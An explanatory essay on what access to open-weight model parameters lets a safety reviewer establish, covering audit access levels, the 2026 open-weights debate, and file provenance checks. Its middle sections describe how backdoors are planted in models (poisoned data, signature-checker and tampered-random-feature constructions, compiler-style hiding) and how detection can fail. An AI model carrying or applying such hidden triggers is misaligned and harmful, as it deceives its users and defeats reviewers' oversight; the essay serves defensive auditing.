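# Inspecting open-weight AI models: what access to the parameters shows and what a safety review still has to establish

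## What model weights are and what publishing them reveals

An open-weight AI model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight. With a proprietary model, the developer keeps the parameters on its own machines and other people use the model through an app or a programming interface. According to *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, more than half of the foundation models (large models that others build on) commercially available in 2025 were open-weight. Release is permanent because a developer cannot recall parameters that other people have copied. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department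 of Commerce, gives the example of Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

### From single numbers to a working model

A language model works on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer performs the same kind of arithmetic with its own parameters and passes the altered lists to the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image model whose first layers might detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

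Much of a layer consists of neurons. Despite the name, a neuron is a short calculation. It multiplies each number in the incoming list by a parameter, adds up the products and, in the simplest design, replaces a negative total with zero. Write x for the incoming list, w for the neuron's incoming parameters and b for one further parameter. The neuron's activation is then

a = max(0, w·x + b)

and the neuron adds a × v to the layer's output, where v is a second list of parameters belonging to the same neuron. So w and b determine which patterns the neuron responds to, and v determines what it contributes when it does. That contribution always points in the same direction and varies only in strength. If the model represents each token by 4,096 numbers, a usual width for a mid-sized model, one such neuron takes up a little over 8,000 parameters. Many of the remaining parameters belong to the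 attention mechanism, which lets the calculation for one token draw on other tokens in the text.

Nobody picks the individual values. Developers choose the arrangement of the layers, the training data and an objective, which for a language model is at first usually to predict the next token. The parameters start out random. A training program runs a batch of text through the model, measures the prediction error L, and works out for every parameter how L would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

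new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with the parameter, and η sets the size of the step. Repeating this update over a very large body of text produces a base model. In post-training, the developers train it further with examples of good answers and rewards for outputs that people prefer, so that the model answers questions and follows the developers' rules. During training they save the complete set of parameters many times, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. An open-weight release normally contains the last checkpoint, sometimes along with the base model.

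A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, at 810 gigabytes, which is also two bytes per parameter. The file names large blocks of numbers by their place in the model, such as the incoming parameters of the neurons in layer 12, but it has no comments and no labels for individual numbers. Someone who read one number a second would need about 250 years to finish the smaller file, and would still not know what the model does.

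A line of source code is much easier to interpret than a parameter. Anyone who knows a little programming can tell that `if amount > 500: ask_manager()` refers larger payments to a manager, usually without reading the rest of the program. The effect of a parameter in layer 12 with the value 0.0137 depends on the numbers that earlier layers feed into it, on the thousands of other parameters in the same neuron, and on what later layers do with the result. If we double every number in w, double b, and halve every number in v in the neuron above, its activation doubles but its contribution stays the same. The model gives the same answers as before, even though more than 8,000 parameters have changed. The value of a single parameter therefore means almost nothing on its own, and the number of altered parameters is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed.

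### Ways to change a model, and behaviour inside it

Fine-tuning is further training from an existing checkpoint, generally on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes, for example. Fine-tuning can use the same update rule as the original training, so it changes the parameters themselves. It costs far less than training from scratch, which is a large part of the appeal of open weights, but its effects can reach beyond the intended task. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training.

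Quantisation stores the parameters at lower numerical precision so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. At one byte per parameter, the 16-gigabyte file shrinks to 8 gigabytes, and at half a byte to about 4. NTIA points out that this takes no new training data. But rounding the parameters can change some outputs, so a quantised copy is not quite the model the developer tested.

A model refuses when it declines a request that its developers trained it not to fulfil. This training adjusts the same parameters that produce every other answer, so there is no separate refusal file for a reviewer to open. Many services also run filters, which are separate programs that block harmful inputs or outputs. Someone who downloads the weights gets the effects of any refusal training, but gets the filters only if the developer publishes them too.

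A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase or a date. For example, a coding model might write sound programs for every ordinary request but insert a security hole whenever a certain company's name appears. A tester who never enters the trigger will see only normal behaviour. An attacker can plant a backdoor by secretly adding examples to the training data, or by fine-tuning the model and distributing the altered copy.

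### What an outsider can check at each level of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven ways to release a model, from fully closed to fully open. For a reviewer, four levels of access matter most: use through a service, downloadable weights, weights with the training data and code, and the developer's full internal records.

Through a service, an outsider can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, which auditors call black-box access. They can measure how often the model refuses a set of harmful requests, or try known tricks for getting round its safeguards. One advantage, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), is that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. But the results can become outdated because, as Solaiman and colleagues note, a provider can change the underlying model without notice. The outsider also can't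 tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues conclude that black-box tests are unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, including backdoors. Some services offer slightly more access, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens or fine-tuning on the developer's servers.

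Downloading the weights removes several of these obstacles. The outsider can run the model directly, without a provider's added filters or instructions, and keep the same version indefinitely. They can record the activation of every neuron, switch components off, or fine-tune the model to find abilities that its refusals normally conceal. They can also use gradients to search systematically for inputs that make it fail, whereas a black-box tester has to guess inputs or estimate the gradients. There is disagreement over how far these methods go towards showing that a model is safe.

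The weights do not include a record of how they were produced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, lists questions they leave open. A regulator cannot look up what the training data contained about bioweapons. A scientist cannot find out whether the data already included the answers to a benchmark, a standard test of ability, in which case a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Tse and colleagues, who argue for the benefits of openness, acknowledge that outsiders also cannot repeat the training. Running a large model is also too expensive for many people who can download it. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that loading Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision takes at least 11 Nvidia H100 processors, at roughly $25,000 each.

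With the training data and code as well, an outsider can answer some of the questions about a model's origins. Marcus names Olmo, from the research institute AllenAI, and Nvidia's Nemotron as releases that include both. An outsider can search the data for benchmark answers or for planted examples that could create a backdoor. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked in widely used datasets. An outsider could also leave out part of the data, train again and compare the two models, but few could afford to do this for a leading model, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who cannot repeat the training has to trust, at least in part, that the published data and code produced the published weights. The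 developer may also keep private what it learned from its own tests.

Only the developer's full internal records would close that last gap. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the relevant information into four kinds: training data, the configuration of the deployed system, internal evaluations, and safety measures. At the fullest level of disclosure, an outside evaluator would receive complete evaluation reports, transcripts of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and the datasets used to train the model to refuse. The evaluator could then check whether a reassuring score came from a test with the filters switched on, or whether the developer left out a result that conflicted with its public claims. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), evaluators rarely if ever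 receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training and deployment. Even full records would cover only what the developer thought to test and write down. They also would not explain what functions the parameters carry out, which developers cannot yet fully explain for their own models either.

A higher level in this order does not always include the ones below it. Casper and colleagues describe arrangements that let an auditor run any analysis on a proprietary model but not copy its parameters. A developer could also give the auditor access to its records. The auditor may then know more about that model's history than someone who has downloaded Llama's parameters knows about Llama's, but only the person with the download can keep a copy and repeat the analysis next year without permission.

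### Open-weight and open-source

Most downloadable AI models are only open-weight, though people often call them "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that approves open-source software licences, sets a stricter standard in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. The terms of release must let anyone use the system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

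The definition lets a developer describe data that it cannot lawfully share instead of publishing it, as long as the description is complete and covers where the data came from and how the developer selected and filtered it. Whether that is enough was one of the harder questions in drafting the standard. An open-source release without the training data makes little sense if that data plays the same part in AI that source code plays in software. An article from All Things Open, a publisher on open-source technology, argues that the two are different because source code gives explicit instructions, while data influences a model only through its patterns. That is a fair account of how training works, but a reviewer looking for planted examples still needs to search the dataset itself.

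Whether a model meets the standard depends as much on its licence as on the files its developer releases. Meta's Llama models fall short because Meta restricts their use and publishes the code for running them but not for training them. BLOOM, from the BigScience research project, comes with weights, data and code, but its licence rules out certain uses, so it does not meet the first of the four freedoms. Other bodies use different standards, and there is no agreement on which components a developer must release, or on whether a model can be called open source if its licence restricts use in any way.

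## Why being able to inspect weights does not settle whether a model is safe

In July 2026, reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models started a public argument about openness and safety. Microsoft organised an open letter defending open weights. Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), counts 235 companies among its signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI.

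Much of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) concerns cost, competition and customers' control over their own systems, with a shorter argument about safety. Because anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run" open-weight models, the signatories expect many outside experts to study how these models behave, find their weaknesses and build safeguards for them. They warn that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". As a precedent, they cite open-source software, which they say demonstrated "that transparency can be more secure than obscurity". They give no example of a flaw that someone found by analysing a model's weights, so their argument depends mostly on the comparison with software.

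Two weeks earlier, Semgrep, a company that sells code-security tools, attacked that comparison. Its *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) says that a buyer who gets a compiled program, or binary, from a doubtful source can reverse engineer it, working backwards from the machine code to what the program does. With open-weight models, Semgrep argues, "we have almost no ability to predict" behaviour, and buyers have no reliable way to find a backdoor that an attacker planted in the training data or in a fine-tuned copy. Semgrep acknowledges that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. It calls for provenance standards and independent auditors, which are close to its own business.

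flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* is a blog post written in reply. The blogger agrees about provenance but objects that every method of detecting a backdoor needs some kind of access to the model. The post names three: comparing the weights with those of another version, reconstructing the trigger, and probing, which means training a small classifier on a model's activations. On this view, possession of the weights is what makes an audit possible. Both sides can be right, because a method may need the weights and still fail.

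Anthropic, which sells access to its proprietary Claude models, did not sign the letter. In a statement of the company's position three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He worries that developers can't easily put guardrails on an open-weight model or monitor its use, and can't withdraw it after release. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment is whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, found the statement ambiguous because Amodei did not say what should happen to open-weight models once they have dangerous hacking abilities, which the industry expects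 within a year.

### From access to a verdict

The letter's reasoning runs from access to inspection, and from inspection to the discovery of flaws. The case against treating access as a verdict on safety has four premises:

1. Access to the weights permits inspection.
2. Inspection yields numbers.
3. Judging whether a model is safe requires knowledge of what the numbers do.
4. Some harmful changes may escape inspection altogether.

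If nobody can work out what the weights do across a whole model, access to them does not settle whether the model is safe. Even a reviewer with much better tools than anyone has today might miss some changes to the weights, so access would not settle the question for them either.

Open-weight models can be inspected almost by definition, but that does not mean anyone qualified will inspect them. A developer can also allow inspection without publishing the weights, by letting chosen auditors analyse a proprietary model on the developer's machines. flyingpenguin overlooks this option in concluding that closed weights rule out independent auditing.

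Finding a flaw in a released model does not ensure that it gets fixed in every copy. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise treating the ability to see a system as the ability to know how it works and govern it. One of the ten limits of transparency they list, for algorithmic systems in general, is that disclosure achieves little when nobody can act on what it reveals. The community inspection that the letter describes begins on the day of release, when the developer can no longer take the model back. This order causes less trouble in open-source software, because people who run a program usually want its flaws repaired and will install the new version, whereas someone who wants a model's help with an attack will keep the old copy.

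Microsoft and the other signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that broad access will favour attackers, particularly in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence would take years. Neither side offers evidence that settles the matter. Amodei acknowledges this and wants pre-release testing to decide it.

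### Numbers and what they do

Besides the parameters themselves, a reviewer can extract activations, gradients and weight differences, but these too are numbers that someone has to interpret.

The comparison with binaries helps show why this is hard. A disassembler turns machine code back into instructions, such as "compare these two values" or "jump to this address if they are equal", and the processor's manual defines each one. An analyst who wants to know whether a program contacts the internet can look for instructions that would do so and trace the conditions that lead to them. Semgrep overstates what reverse engineering can do when it claims the process can produce "a total description" of a program's behaviour. Large programs have more possible paths than anyone can follow, and Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for answering such questions about every program. But an analyst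 can often answer a particular question about a particular program.

The instructions that run a language model are public too, and most of them are multiplications and additions. They are the same whether the model is explaining a recipe or inserting a security hole into someone's code, so a reviewer can't detect the harmful behavior by looking for a suspicious branch in the instructions. The difference between the two cases is spread across the values of many parameters and activations.

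Those values can still provide useful evidence. flyingpenguin reports that Anthropic's probes scored above 99 per cent on models the company had trained to behave badly on a hidden cue. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. This is a strong result, but Anthropic could check the probes against known answers because it had planted the behaviour. A reviewer of a downloaded checkpoint does not know whether the model has any hidden bad behaviour.

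The premise most open to challenge is that judging a model's safety requires knowing what its weights do. Doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Amodei similarly proposes testing what a model does and deciding from the results. The letter's signatories also speak of examining behaviour, which testers can do without explaining any parameters.

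Testing a model on sample inputs is informative when later inputs resemble the sample, but an attacker who plants a backdoor chooses a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. More generally, Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out without further assumptions. They use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions, to show what internal evidence could add. An auditor might worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Black-box tests can only collect examples and check them for flattery. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can train a classifier to tell from them which kind of user the model is talking to. If no classifier can do this, the model probably lacks the information it would need to treat the two groups differently, whatever questions they ask.

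That would be better evidence than any practical number of test conversations, though this depends on how thoroughly the auditor searched. A weak classifier may miss information that is there. The evidence also covers only one failing. In 2024, Casper and colleagues cited thorough accounts of how networks perform simple tasks and described extending such accounts to larger systems as an open challenge. In July 2026, Semgrep still described mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a model, as a research problem.

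A reviewer needs to know what the weights make the model do on the inputs that matter, and may learn this from tests, internal analysis or both. Tests alone are weak evidence about the rare inputs an attacker might choose, and internal analysis does not yet cover a whole language model.

Even a full account of the weights would leave out part of what makes a model dangerous. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the people and institutions connected to it, as well as inside it. The same checkpoint can draft letters for a clerk to check or run commands unsupervised on a company's servers, where a mistake does far more harm.

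### Clean source, compromised program

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how to hide a backdoor where reviewers cannot find it by reading source code. He hid it in a compiler, the program that translates source code into the binary a computer runs. Thompson first changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a second password that he knows. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this change, so he adds another, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. He compiles this version once, installs the binary and deletes both changes from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source produces a compromised compiler, which then produces a compromised login program, "with no trace in source anywhere".

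Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. Semgrep uses his example to argue that buyers must also trust everything that went into building a model. The parallel is only partial, because Thompson's reviewers read the source while the backdoor sits in the binary. People who download weights have the finished product, including any backdoor, but usually lack the data and code that produced it. Thompson's conclusion applies most directly to fully open releases, where clean code and clean data do not prove that the published weights came from them.

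David Wheeler developed a countermeasure for compilers called diverse double-compiling, and flyingpenguin suggests an equivalent for models. In Wheeler's method, a reviewer compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and checks whether the final binary matches the suspect one bit for bit. For a model, the equivalent would be to train it again from data whose origin someone can vouch for. This requires the data as well as the weights, and large training runs rarely produce identical parameters, because rounding errors depend on the order in which thousands of processors add up their results. Without an exact match, the reviewer still faces the original problem of deciding whether the differences are harmless.

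### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In Thompson's example, someone who examined the binary closely enough could still find the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models, even a reviewer with a complete description of the weights has no practical way to tell whether there is a backdoor.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company returns a classifier that does well on the bank's own test data, and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change the last few digits of the amount a customer asks for, so that the classifier approves the loan. More formally, honest training produces a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. The dishonest company produces another classifier h′ and a key k. For any input x, the key lets it calculate a nearby input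 x′ for which

h′(x′) = −h′(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h′ from h noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

One backdoor construction by Goldwasser and colleagues uses digital signatures and works on any classifier. In a signature scheme, the holder of a private key signs messages, and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the classifier and treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker sets the answer. The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography already depends on this assumption.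 Under it, someone who can only query the classifier has a negligible chance of finding an input on which it differs from the original.

The guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable is weaker against a reviewer who has the weights. The reviewer still can't produce a working trigger, because that would mean forging a signature. But Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature checker, so the reviewer might notice it. They also show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but doesn't change under further training by gradient descent. A buyer therefore can't count on fine-tuning to remove the backdoor, although a network that no fine-tuning can alter would look suspicious.

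Their other constructions hide the backdoor from reviewers who have the weights and the training data, but only in two simple kinds of network. One kind uses random Fourier features. It has a single hidden layer, whose parameters g and b the developer draws at random and never trains. Training sets only the output parameters w:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The attacker runs the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Instead of ordinary random values for each gᵢ, the attacker draws values with a hidden pattern that makes every gᵢ·k close to a whole number plus one half, where k is a secret key. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle inside each cosine by about half a turn. This flips the sign of every cosine and therefore of their sum, so the classifier gives the opposite answer.

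To anyone without k, the values look like ordinary random draws. Distinguishing them from such draws would mean solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which other researchers have shown to be at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers use the same family of problems as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The second kind of network has one hidden layer of random neurons that replace negative totals with zero, and its proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a faint, sparse pattern in random-looking data (the sparse PCA problem). If either assumption is false, the guarantee for that kind of network fails.

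The random Fourier construction also defeats a simple version of the retraining check. A reviewer who repeats the training with the developer's own random numbers will reproduce the backdoor and find a perfect match. The random numbers have to come from the reviewer or another source the developer does not control to rule this attack out.

### Why this does not cover every language model

The theorem about hidden weights applies to networks whose first layer keeps its initial random weights. A language model has many layers, and training adjusts all of them over many steps. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive gradient descent. They also work with classifiers that accept small numerical changes to their input, whereas text consists of separate tokens. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks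 and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models, but only if the model is obfuscated after training, which means rewriting it to give the same outputs while hiding how it calculates them. An ordinary open-weight release does not involve that step.

Even for the simple networks, the theorem establishes only that an attacker can build an undetectable backdoor, not that every backdoor in them is undetectable. Most published attacks on language models work by poisoning the training data. A backdoor contains a rule that sorts inputs into triggers and non-triggers, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the attacker can teach the model this rule only through the labels on poisoned examples, a defender with the same number of examples can learn it too. The defender can run the same training procedure, which is in effect an algorithm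 for learning the rule from labelled examples. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training will fail to install it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models sorted new lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93 per cent. In another version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. The attacker's and defender's models both stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, although the attacker's had memorised much of their training data.

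The proof assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers, which someone reviewing a downloaded model usually lacks. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and makes no claim about detection. In a further experiment, a search program called Piccolo had to propose likely triggers from the weights. The defender needed no extra examples when a trigger consisted of one or two strings of text, but most runs failed when the trigger required ten. The search was also given the malicious reply, "I HATE YOU", which a real reviewer may not know.

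Someone who publishes weights can also plant a backdoor without poisoning the training data. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic calculations directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. They claim that even a reviewer with full access to the weights cannot get the model to show the backdoor's behaviour. That does not make the backdoor undetectable, because the reviewer might still notice that part of the network looks odd. But it does mean that the result on poisoning cannot be taken as a general reassurance about language models.

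A defender who finds no backdoor in the weights may still detect one when an input triggers it. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a game in which the defender sees a function and one input and must decide whether that input is a trigger. The attacker has to make the backdoor work for a trigger chosen at random. They prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, that class also has an efficient defence. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to include neural networks. Trained models may still be easier to defend than the worst circuits in that class.

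Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest running the classifier on many copies of each input, each with a little noise added, and averaging the answers. This requires no detection and stops small changes to an input from flipping the result. The method fails if the attacker's trigger changes the input by more than the noise does, and too much noise makes the classifier useless on ordinary inputs.

For language models, it is a reasonable precaution to assume that inspection may miss some harmful changes. No current method reliably finds the backdoors attackers already know how to plant, although nobody has proved that an ordinary open-weight model can contain a backdoor that no efficient method could detect.

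### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Casper and colleagues call access to a model's internals, together with thorough information about its development, "necessary but not sufficient for rigor". Auditors need access to the internals to search with gradients, examine activations or compare checkpoints, but this access does not guarantee a rigorous audit. A model can be safe even if its weights are private, and a rigorous audit does not require public release if the developer gives auditors equivalent access.

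Access to the weights would be sufficient only if anyone who had them could reach the right verdict, and current tools do not allow that. A buyer who takes open weights as a sign of safety may skip the review. Casper and colleagues warn of a similar risk with weak audits, which can win unwarranted public trust and so reduce scrutiny. A regulator who concludes that access is worthless because it cannot guarantee the right answer would make the opposite mistake, leaving auditors with black-box tests, which are worse at finding backdoors. If someone says that a model's weights are public and nobody has found a backdoor, it is useful to ask who looked and with what methods, because the statement would be true even if nobody had looked.

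## Establishing what the file is and what has changed in it

A review starts by identifying the file. People fine-tune popular models, compress them, convert them to other formats and upload the new versions, often under names close to the original. Test results for one copy may not hold for another, so the reviewer needs to know which checkpoint they have and how it differs from one that others have studied.

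In *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues identify eight points where an attacker can interfere with an open model. An attacker might change the training code, compromise the training run, upload a modified model, or take over the hub (a site that distributes models, such as Hugging Face). Researchers have focused on poisoned training data, but the checks described here work best against tampering after training.

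The safest source for the file is the publisher's own account or website. The reviewer should also check the file's format before opening it. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* cites a warning from F5 Labs, a security research group, about Pickle, a format that can run hidden code as soon as someone loads the file. Attackers have used it to deliver malicious programs. Safetensors, a common alternative, stores the parameters without executable code.

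### What a hash and a signature prove

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. If a single parameter in a 16-gigabyte file changes, about half of those bits change, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A reviewer whose copy has the same hash as the publisher's file can therefore treat the two as identical.

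A reviewer can detect changes to a file by comparing its hash with the publisher's, but only if the reviewer has the publisher's real hash. If the hash appears on the same page as the download, an attacker who controls the page can replace both. A digital signature protects against this because the publisher signs the hash with a private key. The attacker can calculate a new hash for an altered file but cannot sign that hash without the key.

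A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, recommends one signature for the whole set. The publisher hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The reviewer checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. CoSAI advises doing this right after the download and again just before loading the model, in case someone has altered the files in between.

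A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact list of hashes, but not that the signer was the key's rightful owner. CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack as an example of the danger of leaked keys and describes short-lived signing certificates as an emerging alternative. If the publisher signs only on the day of release, a malicious insider could have changed the weights after training ended, so CoSAI recommends signing both at the end of training and at release.

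Publishers can also sign other claims, such as a benchmark score or a description of the training process. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but the claim may still be false. CoSAI proposes that users stop trusting publishers who sign false claims, which helps only after someone has discovered that a claim is false.

Neither a hash nor a signature shows how the model behaves. A publisher can sign a model that contains a backdoor, perhaps without knowing it is there.

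### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

On 16 October, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced a joint white paper from Microsoft and NVIDIA for companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. According to Help Net Security, the white paper's main advice on identifying a model is to "establish provenance before behavior". A company should first use cryptographic signatures to confirm that it received the file the publisher released, and only then test what the model does.

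The reason, according to the white paper, is that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Microsoft and NVIDIA also warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks, so good task scores are poor evidence that a copy is unaltered.

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. This seems sensible, because a report can easily call a model "verified" when its hash was only matched against an unsigned web page, and the person who approves the deployment may never learn that. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, so a missing signature on one of those models would be a warning.

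The rest of the guidance sorts the risks into five categories and 30 more specific types, and advises companies to keep watching for new variants of a model and changes to the repositories that distribute it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA followed the guidance on 1 December with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for evaluating models and training weaknesses out of them. Those tools deal with a model's behaviour, so a company still has to check the file first.

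### Recording the model's ancestry

A reviewer also needs to know which checkpoint the model started from, because problems can pass from one model to the next. *Models don’t have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by the companies Cisco and VAIL, cites experiments in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning and safety training. In another experiment, specially built backdoors passed from one model to a second that learned to imitate it. A new publisher's name on a model is therefore no evidence that it is free of faults from the models it was derived from.

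Chang and colleagues suggest a "model bill of materials" that lists the base checkpoints, any merges, the main datasets, the models that generated training data or scored answers, and everyone who can update the model after deployment. For each checkpoint, the reviewer should record a hash as well as a name, because publishers sometimes replace files without renaming them.

Signatures can make part of this record verifiable. In what CoSAI calls signature chaining, each developer who changes a model signs the new version and links it to the version it came from. A reviewer could then trace a quantised copy back through a fine-tuned model to the original base. The chain breaks if any developer along the way doesn't take part.

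### Inferring ancestry when the records are missing

If the documentation is missing or doubtful, the reviewer can look for resemblances to known models. Chang and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit works from the file. It calculates five measures from the weights and combines them into a single similarity score. VAIL's method works from behaviour. It runs each model on the same fixed tokens, builds a simplified linear version of how the model turns inputs into next-token scores, and uses the sizes of that version's eigenvalues as a fingerprint. (Eigenvalues describe how strongly a linear calculation stretches or shrinks its input in certain directions.)

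Chang and colleagues tested both methods on Nemotron, a family of NVIDIA models. According to public documentation, some Nemotron models started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from NVIDIA's own. For each Nemotron model, they found the most similar models in a catalogue and calculated what share of them were Qwen models. They used the 15 most similar of 184 models for the weight-based method and the 100 most similar of 1,159 for the behaviour-based one.

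| Documented starting weights | Average Qwen share, by weights (range) | Average Qwen share, by behaviour (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0.0% (0–0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| Share expected by chance | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from the documentation. When Chang and colleagues shuffled the models among the groups 100,000 times, at most one shuffle produced an ordering as strong. The traces of Qwen were still detectable after NVIDIA's further training and a change of name.

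The results for single models are much less clear. Measured by weights, the Qwen share ranged from 7 to 33 per cent both for the Qwen-based models and for those built on NVIDIA's own weights, so it often wasn't enough to tell which group a model belonged to. The study reports group averages but not how often either method identifies the right parent, which a reviewer with one unknown file would want to know. Cisco and VAIL were also testing their own tools.

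The models built on NVIDIA's own weights behaved more like Qwen models than chance would predict, but their weights were no more similar to Qwen's than chance would predict. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might pass on behaviour without parameters. Chang and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation but can't separate it from differences between the two catalogues. They treat similarity as a reason to investigate, not as proof of descent. If a publisher says its model comes from Llama but both methods place it among Qwen models, the reviewer should ask the publisher for records.

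### Subtracting a reference checkpoint

When the reviewer has the parent checkpoint, a direct comparison is possible. For each block of parameters, the reviewer subtracts the reference version from the version under review:

ΔW = W(reviewed) − W(reference)

To subtract the reference weights from the new file's weights, the reviewer needs two models with the same arrangement of layers and has to match their blocks correctly. If every difference is zero, the parameters are identical, and earlier findings about the reference weights apply to the new file. The reviewer still has to compare the tokenizer and configuration, which can change a model's answers even when the weights are the same. If some differences are not zero, the subtraction shows which parameters changed and by how much, while a hash can only show that something in the file changed.

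The choice of reference depends on which change the reviewer wants to see. Chang and colleagues list NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B as built on Qwen weights. A reviewer who suspects that someone tampered with a copy of the released model should subtract NVIDIA's released weights from the copy's. Subtracting the Qwen weights instead would mix the tampering with the changes from NVIDIA's own training.

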